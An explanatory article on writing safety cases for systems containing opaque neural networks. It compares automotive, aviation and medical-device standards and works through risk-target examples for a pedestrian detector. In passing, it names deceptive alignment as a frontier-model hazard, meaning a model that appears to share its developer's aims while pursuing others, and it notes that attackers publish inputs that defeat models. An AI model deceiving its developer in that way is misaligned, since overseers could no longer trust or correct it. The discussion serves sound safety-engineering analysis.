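# Building safety cases around components whose internals cannot be explained

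## What a safety case is, and what an unexplained component takes away from it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical equipment have followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Engineers now have to write safety cases for systems that contain an opaque component, meaning a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour nobody can derive or check by reading its internals. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have also adopted safety cases. Whether safety cases will work for such systems depends on which parts of the argument an opaque component removes, and on what engineers can use to replace them.

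### The parts of a safety case

The British Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), limits that case to one application in one environment, so a case for a car on city streets does not cover the same car on a mountain track.

Every safety case has a claim, which is a statement that could turn out false, and evidence, such as test reports and failure records. An argument connects the evidence to the claim, and a context defines what the claim covers. Some engineers write these parts down as claims, arguments and evidence, as the UK government does in its manual for military aircraft. Others draw them as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s and has its own names for the parts. The table applies both sets of names to an emergency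 braking system, in which a neural network finds pedestrians in camera images and a controller decides when to brake.

| Part | Name in goal structuring notation | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Goal | The emergency braking system is acceptably safe |
| Context | Context | Passenger car, city streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h |
| Argument | Strategy | Show that each identified hazard is under control |
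| Assumption | Assumption | The list of hazards leaves out no credible one |
| Sub-claim | Goal | Failures to brake for a pedestrian stay below a stated rate |
| Sub-claim | Goal | Braking without cause stays below a stated rate |
| Evidence | Solution | Results on test images, track trials, failure records for the brakes |

If both sub-claims are true and the hazard list is complete, the main claim follows. A reviewer can challenge any of these points, for example by arguing that the list may have a gap or that the track trials may be too unlike a street. The diagram makes such challenges easier to raise but does not resolve them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true.

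A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a failure to brake for a pedestrian. It can arise without a fault, as when a camera in perfect order misses someone against low sun. Car standards treat that kind of shortfall separately, as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the driver fails to react in one such case out of 100. Without the system, the car hits someone once in a million hours. If the system stops the car in nine of every ten of those cases, one collision in ten million hours remains. That collision is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures and that someone has to accept. The residual risk also includes a new risk from the system itself, which may brake hard for a shadow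 when a lorry is close behind.

### How ordinary software earns its place

The brake controller is ordinary software, and there is an established way to include ordinary software in a safety case. The most detailed description comes from aviation, in DO-178C, the standard used for most approvals of airborne software. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, and its requirements become less demanding from A to E.

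Engineers start from a written requirement, for instance that the controller shall brake when an obstacle is too close and the driver has not overridden the system. They split it into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and record which lines of code carry out which requirement. They use this record, called traceability, to check that every requirement has been implemented and that every line of code has a requirement that justifies it, as the survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains. The American regulator, the FAA, notes that DO-178C uses the term "extraneous code" for code that no requirement justifies.

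Tests then have to exercise the structure of the program. The weakest measure of this, statement coverage, asks that every line run at least once. Decision coverage asks that every branch go both ways. At Level A engineers must reach modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which each condition inside a decision must also change the outcome by itself. NASA's *SWE-219*, a handbook page that demands full MC/DC for all safety-critical code, uses an emergency brake as its example. The brake engages if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and the override switch is off. Three tests are enough:

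- reading high, override off: the brake engages;
- reading low, override off: it does not;
- reading high, override on: it does not.

The first two tests differ only in the reading, and the first and last differ only in the switch, so together the tests show the effect of each condition. For a decision with n independent conditions, n + 1 tests can be enough, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

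Engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure coverage to find code that no test has reached. An unreached branch means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program does something nobody asked for. Safety engineers fear the last of these most, and coverage is one of the few systematic ways to find it.

None of this is proof. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) acknowledge that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not apply to software. Aviation relies on structural coverage partly because it has nothing better.

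### Which links a neural network breaks

The network that finds the pedestrians consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled images.

Engineers can specify that the network must find standing adults at 40 metres in daylight, but they cannot write down which patterns of pixels make up an adult, so they supply examples. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a learned component's training examples are its specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network behaves smoothly, meaning that its answer for an input between two examples should fall between their labels.

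An unexplained component also takes away traceability, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) judge it practically impossible to map the tuned values to particular functions, and conclude that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Nobody can identify the weights that handle children, or show that no weights do something unwanted.

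Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it no longer shows how thoroughly the tests have exercised the network's behaviour. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. With an input of 2, a weight of 0.8 gives an output of 1.6, and a weight of −0.8 gives 0. The program is identical in both cases, so the same test covers both equally well, although only the first version responds to the input. The program's one branch depends on whether the total is positive, and a single image will normally exercise both outcomes because the same few lines run for thousands of neurons.

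*DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on automated testing of neural networks, measured the effect. Ten randomly picked inputs ran 100% of the code in every network in the study but activated at most 34% of the neurons, and only 0.3% in one image classifier. The paper proposes neuron coverage, the share of neurons a test set activates, as a better measure than code coverage, and it does distinguish test sets that exercise little of a network from those that exercise more. But it does not restore the lost link to requirements, because no requirement is attached to a neuron and the tester cannot infer from an inactive one which function went untested. Full neuron coverage can also be easy to reach. On one collection of malware files, the ordinary test set already activated every neuron.

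Some links between requirements and code can still be checked when the component is a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, since its arithmetic is simple enough to program from directly. Engineers can then check that the code on board reproduces the network, test the network's outputs against the written requirements, and keep the usual control over versions and changes. They cannot review the network for accuracy and consistency as they would a design. DO-178C does not require that review at Level D, the lowest level that carries any objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet everything Level D does require, but a function whose failure could kill someone would rank well above that level.

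Aviation's standards bodies had reached a similar diagnosis a year earlier in a joint statement of concerns, published in the United States as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988, and in Europe as EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), numbered ER-022. The document reviews the existing standards and explains how and why engineers cannot rely on them for machine learning. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, it concludes that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own, which implies adding to them rather than replacing them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that the follow-on standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026.

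That last paper also cites a study for Europe's aviation regulator which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats the network's output as non-deterministic, which is misleading for a detector, because a network with frozen weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Statistics are needed because an engineer may know that the network finds 999 pedestrians in 1,000 but not which one it will miss. The learned component therefore pushes the safety case back towards the statistical methods that Hayhurst and colleagues had set aside for software.

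### Three meanings of "cannot be explained"

People who call a network inexplicable may mean that nobody can interpret its weights, that nobody can explain a particular output, such as why it detected a pedestrian in one image and not in the next, or that nobody can predict what it will do with a new input. These problems often occur together, but each can occur without the others, and they matter to a safety case to very different degrees.

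Prediction is the one that matters for safety, because risk concerns harm that has not happened yet, so the case has to support a statement about future inputs. A small network with two inputs, each of which can take 256 values, has 65,536 possible input combinations, and a computer can try them all in moments. The engineer then knows how the network will respond to every input, even if its weights are unreadable and it offers no reasons for its answers. Engineers cannot do this for a network that takes camera images, because the number of possible colour images of one million pixels has more than seven million digits. They have to infer behaviour on nearly all of those images from a sample, and the rest of the safety case depends on how good that inference is.

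Readable weights would help because engineers have long predicted what a program will do by reading its code, but other means of prediction can serve. Other means can also replace justifications of outputs, except where a person has to act on the output. For example, when a pilot is weighing a suggested altitude, a reason given in time can stop an error from causing harm. European aviation guidance therefore separates explanations for operators from explanations for engineers and auditors, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. The exception doesn't apply to emergency braking, because nobody has time to read a reason.

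Justifications can still reveal, before release, that a system relies on a misleading cue. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It could score well on test photographs that shared the pattern and then fail on a dog in winter. An engineer who finds such a shortcut has learnt something about how the system will handle future inputs, so the finding belongs in a safety case. But having a sound justification for each of a thousand past detections does not guarantee that the next one will be correct.

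### What fills the gap, and what a frontier model changes

Engineers use four substitutes for reading the code. They limit the domain in which the component operates, so that fewer unfamiliar inputs can reach it. They check the data and the training, which European aviation calls learning assurance, because these produce the component's behaviour. They measure performance on separate data that resemble real use. And they place safeguards around the component, such as a second sensor, a monitor that can overrule it or a person who can step in, so that a wrong output need not cause harm. The substitutes depend on one another. An error rate measured on daylight images supports no claim about driving at night, so the measurement is only as reliable as the domain limits and the data behind it. Some assumptions cannot be checked before release. The National Academies give the example of detectors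 for novel inputs, whose measured accuracy will hold in use only if the novelties engineers thought of resemble those that occur.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. Like the pedestrian detector, it is a neural network with unreadable weights, and all the broken links above are broken for it too. But the detector receives one kind of input, answers one question that has a right answer, and can affect the world only through the brakes. A frontier model takes in text, code and images, and people use it for tasks its developer never listed. Many of its answers have no agreed standard of correctness. It may also run programs or operate other software by itself, and the same request can lead to different results because such models usually choose their words partly at random.

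Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazardous events the developer of a general-purpose model should identify, whereas the braking example began with two obvious ones. Their sample case covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The weapons hazard comes from users with bad intentions, who could do little with the detector, and deceptive alignment has no counterpart in the detector. The context is also harder to write. For the braking system, it specifies a type of car, a kind of street and a top speed. For a general-purpose model, the developer can specify very little until it decides who may use the model and for what.

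## What car, aircraft and medical-device rules ask for

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices must state what a product is for before a regulator or assessor will judge its safety. None of the three sectors requires anyone to explain a network's weights to get approval. Car engineers classify the situations the vehicle may meet, and aviation authorities limit the harm a learned component could do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device's measured performance against one declared use.

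### Cars: parts that break and parts that fall short

ISO 26262, the older of the two main car safety standards, deals with hazards from parts that fail. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability is how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm.

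These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the conversion table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower total is rated QM, for quality management, and needs only ordinary quality control. An airbag that fires without cause is rated D, and a failed rear-view camera is rated B.

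A pedestrian detector that misses someone against low sun has not failed in this sense, so the miss is covered by ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be an inadequate specification, such as one that omits wheelchairs, or a component that performs less well than the specification assumes. The standard applies to functions that depend on the car's awareness of its surroundings, from emergency braking to full self-driving. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision.

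The same component can look hazardous under one standard but not the other. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. The hazard is that the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable. The failure analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Severity and controllability were both rated 2, so under the addition rule exposure must have been rated 2 or lower. The SOTIF analysis used the same two ratings, but it requires further assessment whenever both are above zero, however rare the situation. The example only illustrates the procedure, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that the resulting risk is too high.

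ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios a car might meet into four areas. The examples here are for the pedestrian detector.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: an adult crosses against low sun, and tests show that the detector can miss them |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: someone crosses in a carnival costume, which nobody has tested, and the car would stop | Area 3: someone crosses carrying a mattress, which nobody has tested, and the car would not stop |

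Engineers have to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a known hazardous scenario they can improve the sensor, restrict the function or hand control to the driver, and then test again. If the change works, the scenario moves to area 1. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving, running simulations and analysing triggering conditions. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, so a good search at first lengthens the list of known problems.

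The standard allows some known and unknown hazardous scenarios to remain at release. It has separate clauses for evaluating the residual risk from each kind, because they need different evidence. Engineers can test a known scenario repeatedly and weight the result by how often it occurs on the road. They can't list the unknown scenarios, so they have to estimate the combined risk from how rarely new ones appear in representative driving. Both evaluations work for an opaque component because they depend on what the car does in a scenario rather than how the network arrived at its output.

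The developer of a frontier model can use the same four areas. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, turn unknown problems into known ones, as test drivers do for a car. But ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, and excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Trying to get a model's help with a weapon is closer to such a deliberate violation, and it is one of the main hazards a frontier developer has to address.

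The estimate for area 3 would also be weaker. Low sun occurs about as often after a car's release as before it, but attackers look for inputs that defeat a model, and once someone publishes one, thousands of people can use it. A low rate of new problems during testing is therefore poor evidence about the rate after release, at least for hazards that somebody wants to cause.

### Further car standards and the UN regulation

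ISO 21448 gives little guidance on how to build a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds that guidance and supplements the two older standards. It covers the AI component's safety requirements, data, training and evaluation, and the argument that connects them. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it recommends following its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if the risk can be traced to the model's behaviour.

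UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, was first published in 2020 and is now in its third edition. It centers on a safety case, which the company must write and an independent assessor checks. The standard lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, with many prompts about hazards that a design team might overlook. It also requires indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in use, that a claim in the case has become false. It sets no numerical limit on risk and prescribes no design. This freedom suits a new technology, but two companies can conform with cases of very different strength, so a reader can learn little about a vehicle's safety from conformity alone.

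All of these standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer requires them. The United Nations has been preparing to make the safety case a legal requirement. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to WP.29, the forum where governments adopt common vehicle rules, for a vote planned for June. Governments have six months to object to an adopted regulation before it enters into force, so this one could not apply before about January 2027. The existing UN rule for cars that drive themselves, Regulation 157, covers only automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads.

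Under the draft, a manufacturer needs a safety management system, which the authority audits, and a safety case, which the authority assesses. Track and road tests then check a sample of the case's claims, and the manufacturer has to report on safety after release. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A comparable benchmark is hard to find for a frontier model, because no single profession does everything people use these models for.

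None of these documents excludes large language models by name. Whether a model is covered depends on its function. ISO 21448 covers a language model that helps to plan the car's path, which needs the same evidence as any other planner, but not one that recommends restaurants to passengers.

### Aircraft: a ceiling on how much may depend on the component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority people hand over to them. EASA (2026) describes four levels, and trainers and operators use the sublevels that Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, sets out in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*:

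- Level 0: the system gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1, assistance: a person decides, and the system either improves the information that person has (1A) or helps with the choice (1B).
- Level 2, human-AI teaming: the system takes some decisions or actions itself under human oversight, through cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B).
- Level 3, advanced automation: the system operates with little or no human involvement at the time. People can override it at 3A but not at 3B.

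Mitchell says that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B before 2050.

A system's level of authority is separate from its criticality, meaning how bad the consequences of a failure could be. A camera that counts birds near a runway without supervision is highly autonomous but can do little harm. A display that shows a pilot the wrong height during landing only assists the pilot, but it could contribute to a crash. EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence an applicant must provide.

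The 2024 issue of EASA's concept paper, a guidance document that anticipates future rules, groups the evidence into four building blocks. The first is a trustworthiness analysis, in which the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. The second, AI assurance, includes learning assurance and explanations for engineers and investigators. The third, human factors, covers what the operator sees and how people and the system handle errors. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains after the other three. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects extra safety measures where full insight into a model's logic is not possible. An applicant therefore does not have to make the network transparent, but does have to add such measures if it isn't.

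EASA limits how far such compensation can go. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component at assurance Level A or B, the two levels for software whose failure could kill people. The highest level still allowed is Level C, for software whose failure would significantly reduce safety margins and might cause injuries. The applicant can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The component must also be trained offline, on labelled examples, before it enters service.

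Engineers have little operating experience with learned components and no agreed way to show the very low failure rates that the most critical functions require. EASA has therefore kept these components out of those functions rather than accept weaker evidence. Regulators can relax this limit later if methods improve.

### The European proposals and the engineering standard

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The detailed specifications respond to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and machine learning from examples with labels (supervised) or without them (unsupervised). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to extend the framework later to other methods, including generative AI, so it does not yet cover large language models.

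EASA told Halldale that the proposal will at first limit how critical the systems can be, and that it bars safety-related systems from learning while in use. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone blog 120magl, lists more exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check. If that summary is right, the proposal excludes only the top level of criticality, a looser limit than Bezzecchi and colleagues report. An applicant with a Level B function would need to settle with EASA early which limit applies.

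The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA can approve individual projects through special conditions based on its concept paper.

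EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of that paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

The new issue also seems to treat language models differently. The 2024 issue covered only machine learning, so it excluded language models, which it classed as hybrid AI, a mixture of techniques. Waller's November 2025 slides for EASA, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still list them as hybrid. According to an anonymous blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 03 brings them into scope and allows off-the-shelf models under strict criticality limits. The post also reports that the proposed issue covers only AI built for specific jobs and describes artificial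 general intelligence as impossible to certify at present. If so, a frontier model could qualify for one narrow, minor task but not as a general assistant with open-ended duties. The post covers only the opening chapters of the proposed issue, so an applicant should check the detailed objectives before relying on the post.

Engineers also need an agreed method for meeting such rules. ED-324, known in America as ARP6983, is meant to provide one but has not been published. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due at the end of the year.

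The draft covers equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and air traffic systems on the ground. It applies only to models that are trained by supervised learning and stay fixed in use. Applicants cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment places above Level C, or above the equivalent level for ground systems. It does not cover information security or human factors, and it leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

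Its central concept is the machine learning constituent, a package of one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers treat as a single unit. Conventional safety analysis sets requirements for the package from outside, including performance thresholds and an accepted error rate, and the new checks apply within it. A model that makes some mistakes can therefore pass, provided that it stays within its threshold and the aircraft can tolerate the mistakes.

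The FAA has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose this function because it was undemanding. The pilot still makes the decision, and the function is rated Level D. The company documented the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results against the requirements. The FAA accepted this as a way to show compliance. The precedent is narrow because a bad recommendation would mostly waste fuel.

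Some pilots would prefer stricter rules. The European Cockpit Association, quoted by Halldale, considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. It wants AI held to the same standards as any other component. EASA's ceiling partly meets the association's demands by keeping opaque components out of the most critical functions. Below that ceiling, EASA will accept measured performance and added safeguards in place of the understanding the association wants.

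The ceiling is the hardest part of aviation's approach to apply to a frontier model. Both hazards in the sample case by Feakins and colleagues, help with weapons and deceptive alignment, would rank at the top of an aviation scale, where an aviation authority would refuse to let safety depend on an opaque component. A frontier developer cannot stay under the ceiling by giving the model a less critical function, because the model brings its hazardous capabilities to every function. The developer can restrict who uses the model and what it can reach, but then the safety case depends on those restrictions holding.

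Modest uses are easier to justify. EASA notes that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft a maintenance schedule and then check every line. The safety argument would depend on the check and would need no claim about the model. This approach fails when the model produces more than people can check, or work they cannot judge.

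### Medical devices: one declared use and evidence from patients

The FDA regulates a medical device according to its intended use, which is what the seller intends it to do, as shown by labelling, advertising and other conduct. Software that measures a bone in an X-ray and software that looks for a tumour in the same X-ray have different intended uses, so they may need different evidence even if their networks are nearly identical.

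A device's intended use helps determine its risk class. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, Class II covers moderate risk, and Class III covers the highest risk, including most devices that sustain life. Makers of most Class II devices use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, which creates a category that makers of later products can cite. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

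The FDA authorised IDx-DR, a neural-network system, in 2018 through the De Novo route. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes, and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The company tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and compared its results with those of expert graders. Among the 819 people whose results could be fully analysed, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected it in 173 of them, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The FDA did not need an explanation of the network's weights to judge whether those error rates were acceptable for screening adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

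The trial supports a claim only about the patients, camera type and condition it tested, so it would not justify using the same network on children or to look for glaucoma. Many other AI devices reach the market with less evidence. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI devices, most of them cleared through 510(k), where a maker can often rely on stored scans instead of following patients. "Clinical evidence" can therefore mean anything from a prospective trial to a test on old images, and anyone judging a safety case should find out which it is.

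American law gives weight to explanations in one place. In 2016, Congress decided that some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so falls outside the FDA's control, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. If professionals cannot review the basis for the software's recommendations, it stays under the FDA's control and its maker has to justify it with evidence of its performance.

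The FDA's main guidance on AI devices appeared as a draft in January 2025. It recommends that a maker describe the model and its development, the data and how they were split between training and testing, performance in relevant patient groups, and plans for monitoring after release. A separate guidance, finalized in December 2024, lets makers agree with the agency in advance on certain future changes. FDA guidance is not binding, and applicants should check whether a final version has replaced the 2025 draft.

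The FDA has mostly gathered advice on generative AI. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices in general in November 2024 and those for mental health a year later. The committee can only make recommendations, so neither meeting settled what evidence a developer must supply. In October 2023, the FDA said it had not authorised any device powered by a large language model. The law does not exclude such devices, and a chatbot sold to diagnose illness would count as a medical device like any other.

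The evidence is harder to produce for a chatbot than for IDx-DR. A retinal screen gives one of a few possible results, and experts can establish which is right. Users can ask a chatbot about any symptom in any words, and its reply may be correct in one sentence and dangerous in the next. The developer can run a trial similar to IDx-DR's by limiting the product to one condition and a fixed set of outputs, but the trial would provide evidence only for that narrow medical product, not for the frontier model it is built on.

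A general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets for medical use is normally not a medical device, although many people ask such chatbots about their symptoms. The intended-use rule works well when people use a product as labelled. A safety case for a frontier model that covered only its declared uses would leave out much of what people do with it.

### How the three sectors compare

| Sector | What it requires of the internals | Evidence it takes instead | Highest criticality it allows | Are large language models in scope? |
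|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600, UN draft) | No explanation of individual weights; control over data, design and training | Analysis of hazards and triggering conditions, tests of known scenarios, an estimate of unknown ones, and reports from use | No general ceiling: UL 4600 and the UN draft cover cars that drive themselves | Yes, if the model performs a driving function that the standard covers; a passenger chatbot is outside ISO 21448 |
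| Aircraft (EASA, ED-324/ARP6983 draft) | Enough explanation for operators, engineers and investigators, with extra safeguards where insight is limited | Learning assurance, performance thresholds, limits on the operating domain, and human oversight | Level C in the ED-324 draft; EASA's proposed rules reportedly exclude only catastrophic failures | Outside NPA 2025-07 for now, and frontier models trained by reinforcement learning are outside the ED-324 draft; reportedly inside EASA's Proposed Issue 03 for limited uses |
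| Medical devices (FDA) | A description of the model and its development, but no explanation of individual weights | Performance for the intended use, from stored data or clinical trials depending on the device, with monitoring after release | No fixed ceiling: Class III is open, normally with premarket approval | Yes, if the seller intends a medical use and no exclusion applies; a general chatbot is normally outside |

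## Setting the safety target and the component's share of it

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices judge an opaque component mainly by its measured performance, so engineers must decide beforehand what performance would be good enough. They start with an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the whole system counts as safe enough, and use it to work out how often the component may fail.

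### Choosing an acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the acceptable level of risk but lists several ways to justify the choice. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews them. One is positive risk balance, which requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. Betschinske and colleagues see this reasoning in the standard's example of an emergency braking system that may brake without cause and get the car hit from behind. Such braking may happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To set the limit, engineers divide the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions. If drivers in an invented country cover 500 billion km a year and cause 100,000 rear-end collisions, the system may brake without cause at most once in 5 million km.

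The comparison overstates the harm from false braking, because not every false braking ends in a collision. It also overstates the system's benefit, because such systems typically cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

A target based on human drivers can be set from accident statistics, and the public already lives with that risk. But a system could halve deaths overall and still kill more cyclists than human drivers do, which an average would not show. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the competent and careful driver in the UN draft. A related principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one, so it helps only where a good predecessor exists.

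The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) dates from a British act of 1974. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that regulators often combine it with two fixed limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics say the principle is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. A learned component makes the vagueness worse, because engineers can nearly always collect more training data but can seldom predict how much it would reduce the risk.

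In aviation, the tolerable rate of a failure depends on its severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes five severity classes, from "no safety impact" to "catastrophic". A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" failure less than once in 100,000. The catastrophic limit comes from old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

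These limits are the same for every manufacturer, and nobody can relax them to suit a product. Their weakness is that no practical amount of testing can show that a system fails only once in a billion hours. Aviation gives software an assurance level and has never given it a failure rate, so an applicant cannot meet the limit by quoting a network's error rate.

Medical regulators weigh benefit against risk. The retinal screening system IDx-DR missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease. No aviation authority would accept that rate for a critical function, but a screening test with that rate can still help patients who would otherwise get no eye examination. This approach counts the harm of withholding a useful product. It works best when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, which is true of a patient but not of a pedestrian. It also requires estimates of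 the benefits and harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider formal cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly.

### From a collision rate to a miss rate

Suppose a manufacturer has chosen its criterion and now needs a target for the pedestrian detector. All the figures that follow are illustrative. In the earlier braking example, there is one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 hours and the driver fails to react in 1 of 100 encounters, so without the system there is one collision in a million hours. The manufacturer decides to accept a tenth of that rate, or one collision in 10 million hours.

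1. The tolerable rate of pedestrian collisions is 1 in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
2. Worn brakes, controller faults and other causes get a fifth of this allowance. That leaves 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for collisions that follow a missed detection.
3. Dividing by the encounter rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, gives 0.0008. At most 8 encounters in 10,000 may end in such a collision.
4. Dividing by the chance that the driver also fails, 0.01, gives 0.08.

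The detector is therefore allowed to miss 8 pedestrians in every 100 encounters. In a car without a driver, step 4 no longer applies, and the detector is allowed to miss only 8 in 10,000. This target is a hundred times stricter because nobody can intervene, even though the criterion and the network are the same in both cars. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the same kind of split, in which engineers cap the crash rate and then limit the probability of hazardous behaviour in situations where it could cause a crash.

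A "miss" here means a failure over a whole encounter, not in a single camera image. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case template for perception components that sets a limit on the probability that a component's errors lead to a crash, so harmless errors do not count. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies that template to a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. Engineers cannot calculate the failure rate per encounter by raising the single-image rate to the 14th power, because successive images look alike and whatever hid the car in one will probably hide it in the next.

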